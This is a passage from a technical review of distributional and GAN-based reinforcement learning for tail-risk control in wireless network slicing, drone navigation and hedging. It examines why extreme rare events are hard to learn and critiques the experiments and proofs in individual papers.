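A controller can also train on generated experience that doesn't come from a GAN. Zhang and colleagues trained two neural networks to act as a digital twin of the slicing simulator. One predicts how many packets will arrive next in each slice, and the other predicts the reward. An agent trains in the twin and passes part of what it has learned to a second agent by averaging their network weights. The second agent then continues training in the original simulator.

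With the twin, a double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation, needed 1,000 rounds of 200 decisions in the original simulator to reach an average reward of 0.8, compared with 1,500 without it. The twin also helped a standard DQN and Dueling GAN-DDQN. When the twin is combined with Dueling GAN-DDQN, one model generates experience and a GAN generates returns, so the two uses of generative models are compatible.

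However, Zhang and colleagues train both parts of the twin on squared error, which favours predicting the average. If an allocation earns a reward of 1 in 99 seconds out of 100 and 0 in the other, the twin minimises its error by predicting 0.99 every time. This is accurate enough for an agent that maximises the mean, but an agent trained only in the twin would never encounter the failure. A GAN could in principle generate the occasional 0.

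### Other GAN-based controllers

Researchers have extended both approaches to other networks. *Federated Slicing Resource Management in Edge Computing Networks* gives each of four access points its own version of Dueling GAN-DDQN, which divides computing power as well as bandwidth. The access points share only their generators' parameters, which keeps users' data private. In simulation, the average waiting delay was at least 28% lower and user satisfaction at least 8% higher than with other methods.

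Like Dueling GAN-DDQN, it chooses actions by their mean returns. Each generator outputs 30 particles at a time. If the particles behaved like independent samples, an outcome with a probability of 1% would appear in about a quarter of sets, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear in about one set in 3,300. An operator would therefore need very many particles to measure a URLLC-level tail, even if the generator had learned it perfectly.

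Weng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Content Caching Policy Based on GAN and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar combination to caching. Their algorithm, QGAN, decides which content small base stations should store when nobody knows in advance what will be popular. In simulation, it learned faster and had lower transmission costs than three classical caching policies and one reinforcement learning algorithm, but neither measure tests how accurately it estimates the tail of a distribution.

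Training GANs to generate training data uses computing power and bandwidth that 5G networks may not have to spare. To address this, Mehdipourchari proposes OGAN, which divides these resources between cloud and edge computers that train several GANs, and then combines the generated data with real data to train URLLC controllers.

In *GAN-Enhanced Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Framework for Semantic-Aware Resource Allocation*, John (2026) proposes a GAN that generates traffic for training a slicing controller. The paper reports spectrum efficiency 20 to 25% higher than that of a standard controller, but the standard controller lacked both the GAN and the new method's information about each packet's importance, so the GAN may not have caused the improvement. The paper says the reward will account for this importance, but the reward it defines contains only spectrum efficiency. The average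 latency is 40 ms, well above the 0.1 to 1 ms that the paper gives as the URLLC requirement.

John also confuses the two uses of GANs. The paper describes Hua and colleagues' method, GAN-DDQN, as generating extra training data for a controller with continuous actions, but GAN-DDQN generates returns and chooses from a fixed list of allocations. The paper's reference list also replaces "distributional reinforcement learning" with "Deterministic policy gradient learning" in the title of their conference paper, *GAN-based deep distributional reinforcement learning for resource management in network slicing*.

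Some recent wireless research uses diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise step by step. *Improve the Training Efficiency of DRL for Wireless Communication Resource Allocation* (2025) uses them to generate actions for the agent to try and rewards for it to learn from, while two ordinary neural networks estimate mean returns. *Generative Diffusion Models for Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Uslu, Hadou and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as the controller. The model learns to imitate a near-optimal expert that varies its decisions at random, and then generates a new power setting for each time step. In simulated networks with interfering users, it performed close to optimally. However, the service requirements apply to long-run averages, so they could be met even if a user had long periods of poor service.

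## Results of distributional control in networks and robots

The GAN-based network controllers maximised average rewards, so experiments with them did not test whether choosing actions based on the tail of a learned distribution prevents rare failures. Experiments with some controllers that learn distributions without a GAN do test this, and the clearest result comes from a small drone. The evidence from networks is weaker, partly because designers can often penalise lateness directly.

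### Five network services with separate targets

*Distributional-Utility Actor-Critic for Network Slice Performance Guarantee* (Chen, Lan and Choi, 2023) presents an algorithm that lets an engineer set a different tail objective for each network slice. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, evaluates them. The critic learns a return distribution on a grid of 51 values, much like C51, and a utility function turns the distribution into a score.

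In the experiments, five slices share a base station. Each slice is an agent that requests bandwidth and picks one of three rules for dividing it among its users. The reward is the slice's total data rate, and the return Z is the discounted sum over an episode of 100 steps. Each slice has a threshold η and must exceed it with a required probability σ. The simplest utility is P(Z > η). Another is

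$$U = \sqrt{P(Z > \eta) - \sigma}$$

which rewards a slice for doing better than its required probability. (It has no real value while a slice is below its target.) After training with this utility, every slice met its target:

| Required probability | Achieved: moving users within 20 m | Achieved: stationary users within 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
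| 95% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

When users were stationary and within 20 m, the slice with the 99% target exceeded its threshold 15% of the time before training and 99% afterwards.

These figures measure the tail itself, which is unusual in this field. But the comparison with other methods was uneven, because none of the baselines was designed for the goal by which Chen and colleagues judged them. Two were simple rules for sharing bandwidth, one learned a distribution but maximised its mean, and one maximised CVaR. An ordinary agent could learn P(Z > η) from a reward of 1 whenever an episode's return exceeds η, as long as its state includes the return so far. Without that baseline, or one that maximises the mean under a constraint, the results don't show that the agent needed to learn a distribution.

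The convergence proof has a gap too. It concerns the update

$$Q_U(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_U(s',a')\right]$$

where Q_U is supposed to be the score under the utility U. But U appears only as a label. This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy, and its only solution is the ordinary expected value, whichever utility the engineer picks.

The paper's introduction mentions latency percentiles as a possible objective, but the experiments use only data rates. In the public dataset behind the simulator, each URLLC user sends ten 125-byte packets a second, or 10 kb/s. Such users need low latency far more than a high data rate.

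The simulator is a neural network that predicts the next data rate from the recent past. Its training data came from Colosseum, a large radio emulator, and from a testbed with nine devices in a shielded room. Training minimised the average absolute error, which favours predicting the median. If the data rate collapses in one step out of 100, the simulator minimises its error by never predicting a collapse. A slice that reaches 99% in this simulator might therefore do worse on a real network, and Chen and colleagues leave real networks for future work.

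### Controlling late packets without a learned distribution

Most slicing controllers handle lateness more directly. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) reports that designers often write service requirements into rewards, constraints or penalties.

In *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (Tehrani and Alsoliman, 2025), an agent rents radio blocks for an operator and tries to use as few as possible while keeping the probability of a late packet below a limit. The reward combines the number of blocks with the measured share of packets that arrive on time, and the agent does not learn a return distribution.

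They found that this reward can fail under heavy congestion. When every packet is late, adding a few blocks shortens the delays but doesn't make any packet on time. The agent is penalized for requesting blocks and gets no reward for the shorter delays, so it learns to request none. Tehrani and Alsoliman changed the reward to avoid this. A CVaR objective would also help, because it improves when late packets become less late.

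They also tested their agent on Colosseum and report an average delay 38% lower than the baselines', which included agents trained to limit average delay. The comparison between a deadline objective and an average-delay objective is useful, although the main result is itself an average.

*SafeSlice* (2025) adds a safety layer to a slicing agent. A separate model predicts the latency of each allocation, and the layer replaces any allocation predicted to exceed the latency limit with the nearest one predicted to meet it. This protects users only if the model predicts rare delays correctly.

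Another way to shorten the tail is to send the same job to several servers and use the first answer. If two servers are each slow 10% of the time, independently, both are slow only 1% of the time. *SafeTail* (Shokhanda, Pal and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to choose among the 31 possible combinations of five servers. The agent receives a penalty if it misses a target latency while leaving servers unused, or if it beats the target using more than one server. Shokhanda and colleagues measured the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of latency and report near-optimal performance, better than most of the simpler rules they tried. However, their simulation added bell-shaped noise to predicted computing times, which makes extreme delays rarer than they would be if servers sometimes stalled suddenly.

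Learned controllers don't always beat fixed rules. *Learning to Remember* (2026) compares a learned autoscaler, which adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes, with KEDA, a widely used rule-based autoscaler. KEDA had lower latencies across all requests, but its average latency did not reflect short bursts in which more than 10% of requests took longer than the 50 ms limit. For data centres, *PonyTail* (2026) points out that queueing theory has already identified optimal scheduling policies for tail latency. Under those policies, the main way left to reduce queueing is to process each request faster. A learned scheduler should have to beat those policies as well as an agent trained on average delay.

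Learning a distribution of returns may not change an agent's choices. In a rare check of this, the scheduling study *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) ranked the available actions by mean return and by the 0.95-quantile of the return. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and the same action came first in 89.7% of states. The 0.95-quantile is at the good end of the distribution, so this doesn't directly test the effect of caution. But in the paper's illustrated example, the better action was better at every quantile shown, so a cautious agent would choose it too.

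Some new controllers don't observe tail latency. The agent in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026) observes the average latency and throughput of each service. Using average latency alone, it would rate the system with rare 50.9 ms stalls slightly above the simple queue.

### Acting on old information

The controllers in all these network studies try to reduce delay or improve service. In a delayed control loop, the agent cannot control the delay, and it has to steer the machine even though its observations arrive late or its actions take effect late. For example, if a drone flies at 1 metre per second and its latest photo is 150 ms old, the drone is 15 cm from where it was when the photo was taken.

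The spread of the gaps between updates can matter as much as their average. *When Mean Age Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that lengthening every gap can improve tracking. Suppose a sensor usually waits one step between updates, but one gap in ten lasts 20 steps. On average, its latest measurement is about 7.1 steps old. If every gap becomes one step longer, the sensor sends about a quarter fewer updates, yet the average age falls to 6.1 steps because long gaps take up 54% of the time instead of 69%. *Diffusion Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Version Age of Information Scheduling* (2026) proposes a distributional agent that controls the tail of a similar measure, how many versions out of date a receiver's information is.

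In *Learning from Delay Distributions*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) designed D2AC, an agent for random delays that it cannot change. It is unrelated to *D2 Actor Critic*. They also measured real delays on a drone's Wi-Fi link. Round trips took up to about 10 ms, or roughly 80 to 200 ms including the time to take a photo.

The usual approach adds every action since the last observation to the state. With four possible actions and a delay of five steps, each observation can come with 4⁵ = 1,024 different histories. D2AC leaves the state alone and changes the learning target:

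$$Z(s_t,a_t) = \sum_k p_k\left[r_{t+k} + \gamma\, Z(s_{t+k+1},a_{t+k+1})\right]$$

Here p_k is the probability that the action's delay and the observation's delay add up to k steps. If each delay is one or two steps with equal probability, the total is two steps 25% of the time, three steps 50% and four steps 25%. The target weights the later rewards and returns by these probabilities. The agent needs to know the delay distribution in advance, but not the delay of each message.

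This design suits D2AC, which maximises the mean return, but it is much less suitable for tail-risk objectives. D2AC ignores any delay whose probability is below a threshold. Its formula, read literally, also averages the possible returns instead of mixing their distributions, so an even chance of 0 or 10 would become a certain 5. Finally, its critic models every return distribution as a bell curve. For the earlier stalling route, where 1% of commands take 100 ms, a bell curve with the same mean and variance would put 27% of delays above 10 ms and almost none near 100 ms.

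### D2AC on simulated robots

Yu and colleagues tested D2AC on five simulated robots with three patterns of random delay, training each agent eight times. Their main comparison included five other methods, one of which received the exact delay at each step. D2AC had the highest average reward outright in 12 of the 15 combinations of robot and delay pattern. The largest differences came with uniformly distributed delays, where D2AC scored 4,267 on the two-legged walker and 3,862 on the humanoid, compared with 2,568 and 2,302 for the next best method.

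D2AC was less impressive when the delay was always five steps, scoring 3,002 on the four-legged robot task, compared with 5,458 for a method designed for constant delays.

The next table shows how much each part of D2AC contributed under gamma-distributed delays, which resemble real Wi-Fi delays. The ordinary agent is soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

| Agent | Walker | Hopper | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
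|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 2,021 | 1,574 | 61 | 110 |
| With delay-weighted targets | 3,377 | 3,185 | 772 | 539 |
| With weighted targets and a distribution (D2AC) | 4,585 | 3,331 | 2,857 | 4,847 |

Adding the distribution made little difference for the hopper but a very large difference for the humanoid. Some of that difference may come from the software, because Yu and colleagues built the first two agents on a separate code library and based D2AC's critic on another algorithm. They also didn't test a distribution without the weighted targets.

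All these scores are averages, so a humanoid could score 4,847 by walking steadily, or by usually walking faster and sometimes falling. Yu and colleagues don't report falls or the worst episodes, so their results show only better average performance under random delays, much as the Atari results did without delays. They ran the control experiments only in simulation.

### A drone that adjusts its caution

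In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023) trained a drone to reach a goal through obstacles it hadn't seen before. The drone had four laser sensors, so it could miss anything between the beams. It earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 25 for a collision, with small penalties for each step and for flying within 20 cm of an obstacle.

The drone used IQN and could choose actions by the mean return or by CVaR at any level. To set the level during flight, it measured the spread of the lower half of its predicted returns:

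$$V = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N/2}\left(q_i - q_{N/2}\right)^2$$

where q_i is the i-th of N quantiles, so q_{N/2} is the median. For Bista's drone, V is 1.5 for hovering and 134 for moving. With the settings Liu and colleagues used, their update rule is equivalent to

$$\tau = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{V - c}}$$

where c is fixed at the start of the flight. When V is well below c, the drone averages nearly all the returns, and when V is well above c, it averages only the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as a forecast from past changes in V, but those changes cancel out and leave only the current value.

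They compared the agents in 100 random simulated environments with 12 obstacles each:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 56% | 39% | 8.3 s |
| IQN, mean return | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| IQN, worst 50% | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| IQN, worst 25% | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| IQN, worst 10% | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| IQN, adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

This experiment is the section's best evidence that acting on a learned distribution reduces rare failures, because it separates the effect of using the distribution from the effect of learning it. IQN collided about as often as DQN when it acted on the mean return, but its collision rate fell by more than half when the same trained network acted on the worst 10% of returns. However, the most cautious agent ran out of time in 24% of environments. The adaptive agent collided in only two fewer environments out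 of 100, but it was much faster and reached the goal more often. With only two obstacles, all the agents performed similarly.

Liu and colleagues then flew a real 27.5-gram drone 45 times, in three cluttered indoor spaces. A laptop ran the policy and a motion-capture system tracked the drone's position. The agent that used the mean collided in 5 of its 15 flights. The adaptive agent and the one that always used the worst 10% each completed all 15 without a collision, and the adaptive agent took 15 to 20% less time. With only 15 flights each, their collision-free results are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 18%. In a separate test, every agent got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle.

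The experiment had no constrained baseline and no agent trained with a larger collision penalty. A larger penalty might have prevented as many collisions, but each setting would have required training a new agent, whereas IQN can change its caution in flight. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* gives a reason to try a constraint as well, since an agent that maximises the mean under a CVaR limit learns from its successful episodes as well as its bad ones.

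Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object to rules that set caution from a single signal such as V, because with limited sensors two situations can look alike even though one is much more dangerous. Their agent gives each quantile a weight and scores an action using the least favourable weights from a permitted set. CVaR at 10% is a rule of this kind, in which no quantile may have more than ten times its equal share of the weight. The team reports fewer collisions and more successes across several simulated environments and vehicles. The designer still has to choose the size of the permitted set, which determines how cautious the agent is.

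### A tail penalty and an average penalty

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) compared a tail penalty with a simpler one in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*. Their simulated wheeled robot had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps while avoiding ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. All three versions of the agent learned 32 quantiles of the return. One had no safety penalty, one penalized the average cost of violations, and one penalized the CVaR of that cost.

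In 100 test episodes, the robot agent with no penalty reached 239 goals, the one with the average penalty reached 329, and the one with the CVaR penalty reached 448. The paper lists the CVaR agent's success rate as 100% because it reports success rates relative to the best agent.

The safety results are much less clear. The average violation cost was 0.05 without a penalty, 0.06 with the average penalty and 0.05 with the CVaR penalty. According to the abstract, the method led to fewer collisions, but the results table has no collision counts and no CVaR for the test episodes. The experiment shows that the robot reached more goals at about the same average violation cost, but not whether the worst episodes improved.

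It is also unclear how the penalty changed the robot's behaviour. The training loss is roughly

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{quantile}} + \lambda\left(\mathrm{CVaR}(C) - c_{\max}\right)^2$$

where C is the violation cost, c_max is its limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Enwerem and colleagues calculate the CVaR from a batch of 128 costs stored in memory. Those costs don't change when the network's weights change, so the second term, as written, has no gradient and cannot tell the network how to become safer. The agents trained on the worst 10% and the worst 5% of costs also reached exactly the same number of goals, 448 each.

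## Why the extreme tail is the hardest part to learn

The drone that avoided collisions acted on the worst 10% of its predicted returns, and an agent sees many of those in training. URLLC targets concern one packet in 100,000, which is ten thousand times rarer. At that level, a distributional agent can go wrong for four separate reasons: its model may be too coarse to represent the event, its training loss may barely change when the event is missing, its generator may produce the wrong shape of tail, and its data may contain too few examples.

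### How far a list of quantiles reaches

The lowest of QR-DQN's N quantiles is at level 1/(2N), so a bad outcome with a lower probability than that doesn't affect any stored value. With 51 quantiles, this threshold is about 1%. To represent an outcome with a probability of 0.00001, the agent would need more than 50,000 quantiles for every state and action.

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar limit for any model made of M equally weighted samples, or particles, however the agent trains it. Such a model can only give an event a probability of 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on. If the true probability is positive but below 1/(2M), the model gives the event either zero probability or more than twice its true probability.

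The extreme tail also causes errors in CVaR estimates. Suppose one packet in 1,000 takes an extra 50 ms, and the model has 128 equally weighted particles. The true extra delay averages 50 ms over the slowest 0.1% of packets and 6.4 ms over the slowest 1/128. The model's estimates of these two averages are identical because both depend only on its slowest particle. Since the true averages differ by 43.6 ms, at least one estimate must be off by 21.8 ms or more.

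C51 avoids this limit if its grid extends far enough, and IQN avoids it in principle. But when IQN draws eight random quantile levels per training step, only about one step in 12,500 includes a level in the outermost 0.00001.

Adding quantiles also makes the outermost ones harder to estimate, because they move into regions with few outcomes, where a small error in probability becomes a large error in the quantile. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) analyses a learner that has n samples from every state and action, with rewards that become rare near the ends of their range. The paper's bound on the average error across quantiles does not depend on the number of quantiles, m. For distances that emphasise the worst quantile, the bound grows at a rate approaching √(m/n), and the paper constructs an example in which nearly this growth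 is unavoidable. Going from 51 quantiles to 51,000 could therefore require up to about 1,000 times as much data for the same guarantee.

### How little a rare delay changes the loss

The Wasserstein distance is an average over all outcomes. If a model replaces a 50 ms stall that has a probability of 0.00001 with an ordinary delay, the distance changes by at most

$$50 \times 0.00001 = 0.0005 \text{ ms}$$

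Predicting every packet half a microsecond too late causes the same size of error as missing the stall. Minimising this distance therefore gives no priority to correcting the missing stall over the trivial shift.

Other versions of the distance give more weight to large gaps. Averaging the squared gaps and taking the square root gives about 0.16 ms for the missing stall, and measuring only the largest gap gives the full 50 ms. QR-DQN's convergence proof uses the largest gap, but the 51-quantile distribution that the algorithm approaches may still omit the stall.

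C51's cross-entropy loss is not very sensitive either. If the network predicts a hundredth of the stall's true probability, its average loss rises by about 0.000036. The loss rises more, by about 0.00005, if the network predicts 49.5% for an outcome whose true probability is 50%. A Wasserstein GAN has the same weakness as the distance it approximates, because a critic with a slope of at most 1 can gain only 0.0005 by detecting the missing stall.

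### What a generator can produce

The noise that a GAN's generator receives limits the tail it can produce. Most finite neural networks have bounded slope, also called Lipschitz continuity, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. For a generator G with one output, it follows that

$$P(|G(Z)| > t) \le P\left(|Z| > \frac{t-|G(0)|}{L}\right)$$

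where Z is the noise and t is above |G(0)|. The output can be extreme only if the noise is extreme, and extreme Gaussian noise is very rare.

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a function with bounded slope cannot turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed output, meaning one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, give a stricter limit for Gaussian noise:

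$$P\left(|G(Z)-\mathbb{E}[G(Z)]| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-t^2/C^2}$$

The constant C grows with the slope limit and the spread of the noise. More data or a larger network may change C but not the shape of the tail. Tam and Dunson extend the result to standard diffusion models.

*Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) proves a more exact result for networks made of finitely many linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. If the input is Gaussian noise and the output has no upper limit, the output's upper tail approaches a Gaussian one, because far enough from zero the network is on its last linear piece and only stretches and shifts the noise. If the noise is uniform, the output is bounded. A GAN trained this way in the paper on very heavy-tailed data never produced a value beyond ±15.

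Even the simple queue with a mean delay of 1 ms has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, because its delay is exponential. Suppose a generator that turns Gaussian noise into delays matches this distribution exactly, except for the slowest 0.135% of packets, which take more than 6.6 ms. If its output continues as a straight-line function of the noise beyond that point, it underestimates the probability of exceeding 10 ms by a factor of about 1.7, and of exceeding 20 ms by a factor of about 2,800.

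The theorems don't rule out a rare stall of fixed length. A generator could output 0.9 ms for most noise values and 50.9 ms for the most extreme 0.00001 of them, with a very steep climb in between. Because its output is continuous, it would also have to produce some delays between the two. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, study this steepness without assuming any limit on the slope. For standard Gaussian noise,

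$$\mathrm{Var}(G(Z)) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla G(Z)\rVert^2\right]$$

so a widely spread output requires a steep generator on average. They prove similar limits for higher moments and for distributions with separate peaks. Steep functions can amplify numerical errors, so a generator that is able to produce the right tail may still be hard to train.

The limit on the tail's shape matters most when the network models raw delays, which may be unbounded. It matters less for GAN-DDQN because clipped rewards and discounting keep its returns bounded.

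### Failures that the agent rarely sees

An agent draws its training batches from a replay buffer, which is its memory of past steps. If each packet has a 0.00001 probability of stalling, a buffer of one million packets would contain about ten stalls, and by chance alone that count could easily be a third too high or too low. With batches of 64, about one batch in 1,560 would include a stall. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that collecting more extreme samples often requires risky or expensive exploration.

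When extreme outcomes do occur, they can disrupt training. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) simulated an ordinary learner whose rewards had infinite variance, a property that earlier studies had observed in wireless transmission times. The learner's error did not settle and sometimes grew. Their remedy skips any update above a size limit that rises during training. The agent can then learn the mean, but the method is poorly suited to learning the tail because it skips the largest updates.

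The Bellman update can also erase a risk that should accumulate, as it did with four quantiles in the two-hop example. More quantiles don't always prevent this. If a packet crosses ten hops that each stall with probability 0.5%, about 4.9% of packets stall somewhere, which is common enough for 51 quantiles to represent. But each hop's own risk is too small to affect the outermost quantile, so the learned distribution still includes no stalls.

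Haußmann and Kandemir tested for this kind of loss with a risky action that leads to a catastrophe either immediately or two steps later. When the catastrophe came two steps later with a probability of 0.5%, six methods with 128 particles misjudged that probability by factors of roughly 120 to 4,900. Particle methods needed about 2,000 particles to locate the catastrophe.

The paper's method learns the density of the returns rather than a fixed set of particles. It trains a network on returns with added noise, then generates new returns by removing noise in steps. In the same test, its probability estimate was off by only about 17%. At 128 particles, it beat the best particle method in all 60 rare-event comparisons. When the particle methods had 512 particles and used comparable computing power, it won 40 of 60.

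However, the new method made the rare outcome much too spread out. With 2,048 particles, its error in the CVaR of the worst 0.1% was 6.9, compared with 0.30 for one competing method. Even the rarest catastrophe in these tests had a probability of 0.2%, which is 200 times the probability of a late packet when one in 100,000 is late.

### Fitting a tail beyond a threshold

Extreme value theory offers a way to extend a distribution beyond the available data. Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024), in *EX-DRL*, use its generalized Pareto distribution to model the worst 5% of returns, and keep ordinary quantiles for the rest. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

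1. It fits a generalized Pareto tail to the lowest 5% of the agent's current quantiles.
2. It draws samples from that tail and from the other quantiles.
3. It discounts the samples and adds the reward to produce targets.
4. It trains the quantiles on these targets with the quantile regression loss.

A neural network outputs the tail's scale and shape parameters for each state and action. Malekzadeh and colleagues restrict the shape parameter to values between 0 and 1, so the modeled tail is always heavy and has a finite mean.

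EX-DRL was tested on option hedging, in which a bank trades options to offset the risk from its customers' orders. Each simulation lasted 30 days, with trading costs of 1% of the option price, and each evaluation used 5,000 scenarios. The table compares EX-DRL with QR-D4PG, the same kind of agent without the fitted tail, at an annual share-price volatility of 50%. Numbers closer to zero are smaller losses.

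| Training objective | Mean: EX-DRL | Mean: QR-D4PG | Tail quantile: EX-DRL | Tail quantile: QR-D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, worst 5% | −4.67 | −5.10 | −9.51 | −9.86 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −5.07 | −5.22 | −9.68 | −10.66 |
| VaR, worst 1% | −5.00 | −5.08 | −12.66 | −14.47 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −5.35 | −5.25 | −13.00 | −14.58 |

The tail quantile is at 5% in the first two rows and at 1% in the last two. EX-DRL reduced the loss at that quantile in every row, by up to 12.5%, but its mean was slightly worse in the last row. QR-D4PG was slightly better at volatilities of 10% and 40%, which Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute to using the same 5% threshold at every volatility.

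These results show that the agent's losses were smaller, but not that it predicted them more accurately. The algorithm fits the tail to its own estimated quantiles, not to observed losses, so the extra samples add no information about rare events. With 100 quantiles, for example, each fit would use about five estimates.

The printed loss also averages the tail samples and the other samples separately, then adds the two averages, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes half of the total weight. An agent that minimised this loss exactly would put its 5% quantile at the target's 0.5% quantile. This extra caution might explain part of the improvement.

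The simulated share price follows a standard random walk without jumps. This makes extrapolation easier because the test contains no sudden crashes with a separate cause.

Gao and colleagues instead fit the tail to observed costs. Their algorithm replays extreme samples more often and reuses data from earlier policies, and they report fewer safety violations during training. But they set the threshold at the average cost, which is low for a theory about extremes. To correct for the older data, they also multiply each cost by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. If an action becomes twice as likely, a cost of 20 becomes 40. Counting the original cost twice would give the same average without creating a more extreme outcome.

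*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses a fitted tail to estimate CVaR while training a hedging policy directly. The resulting policies had lower losses in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the usual CVaR estimate, and behaved similarly in normal conditions. The gradient calculation treats the threshold as fixed, so the result still depends on which threshold is chosen.

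### Changing the noise or the units

Another approach is to feed the generator heavier-tailed noise. Huster and colleagues use

$$Z = \frac{U^{-\xi}-1}{\xi}$$

where U is uniform between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. With ξ = 0.5, the most extreme 0.00001 of noise values are above about 630, compared with 4.3 for standard Gaussian noise. A network made of linear pieces preserves ξ in its output unless the output is bounded.

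If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite and the usual Wasserstein distance may be too. Pareto GAN therefore takes a root of each distance, so with a square root, a gap of 100 ms counts as 10. This stabilises training but makes rare long delays count even less in the loss.

Huster and colleagues trained their GANs on less than a tenth of each dataset and tested them on the rest, so the test included events more extreme than those in training. On 136 million keystrokes, Pareto GAN's tail error for the gaps between keystrokes was 21.1, compared with 59.5 for a GAN with Gaussian noise. On daily views of Wikipedia articles, the errors were 4.5 and 8.6. These results are good evidence that the right noise helps when the data have a heavy tail. The method estimates ξ from the training data and assumes the same pattern continues beyond them.

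Jaini and colleagues use Student-t noise and let the model learn how heavy its tails should be. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) warns that heavy-tailed noise can make training unstable, and transforms the data instead. The method replaces each value x with log(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, trains an ordinary flow model, and reverses the transformation afterwards. A delay of 1,000 ms becomes about 6.9, which is much easier to learn. In 2,880 runs across 144 test settings, this was the only method without a severe training failure.

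The transformation makes the problem easier but does not remove the theoretical limit. A flow model with bounded slope and Gaussian noise still produces at most a Gaussian tail before the transformation is reversed, and at most a lognormal tail afterward. A lognormal tail is much heavier than a Gaussian one but eventually lighter than the power-law tails in the tests. Huster and colleagues found that a GAN with a lognormal tail undercounted extreme events.

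### Making rare events common in a simulator

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names importance sampling as the main alternative to extrapolation. Greenberg and colleagues used it in training by making dangerous conditions more common and reweighting the episodes. Engineers can also use it to estimate how often a system fails.

Suppose a deep radio fade affects one episode in 10,000 and causes a failure 10% of the time, so the true failure probability is 0.00001. If the engineer puts a fade in half of 1,000 simulated episodes, about 50 end in failure. Fades are then 5,000 times as common as they should be, so each fade episode gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true value. Ordinary simulation would need about five million episodes to produce as many failures.

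The weights are correct only if the engineer knows how often fades occur. If fades affect one episode in 1,000, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. The simulator must also respond to a fade as the real network would. GAN-refined traffic may make the simulation more realistic, but it does not measure how often overloads happen.

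López and colleagues also cover subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If 10% of episodes reach a long queue, 10% of those reach a longer one, and so on for five steps, the final event has a probability of 0.00001. The simulation can concentrate on one step at a time. This works well when failures develop gradually, but it helps little when the system stalls suddenly without a long queue forming first.

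*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) tests its agent by adding rare penalties to standard simulated tasks. This is a useful test of whether an agent can learn a known risk, but it can't show that the agent would anticipate a kind of failure the designer left out.

### When the data contain no such event

Suppose two networks have the same exponential delays with a mean of 1 ms, except that equipment resets in the second give one packet in a million a total delay of 200 ms. A sample of 100,000 packets from the second network has about a 90% chance of containing none of these packets.

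The difference matters for CVaR because the slowest 0.001% of packets average about 12.5 ms in the first network and 31 ms in the second. If the sample contains no resets, a generalized Pareto fit would normally estimate about 12.5 ms for both. Assuming heavy-tailed noise would raise the estimate, but the result would depend on the assumed shape of the tail rather than on the resets.

If engineers know about the resets, they can add them to the simulator. Otherwise, they must collect enough packets to observe the resets or accept that the estimate excludes such failures.

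## Testing whether a learned tail is true

A distributional agent outputs a tail for every action, even if its training data contains too few failures to estimate that tail. An engineer can check the tail by restarting a simulator many times from the same state and comparing the returns with the prediction. The engineer can also ignore the prediction and count how often the finished controller fails.

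### A test for predicted trade-offs

Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared predicted and actual returns one state at a time. The study came out in July 2026, and Prasad revised it in November. It concentrates on states where the predicted distributions could change a decision because neither of the two actions with the highest means is at least as good at every quantile. Prasad measures such a trade-off by the excess Wasserstein gap:

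$$\Delta = W(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

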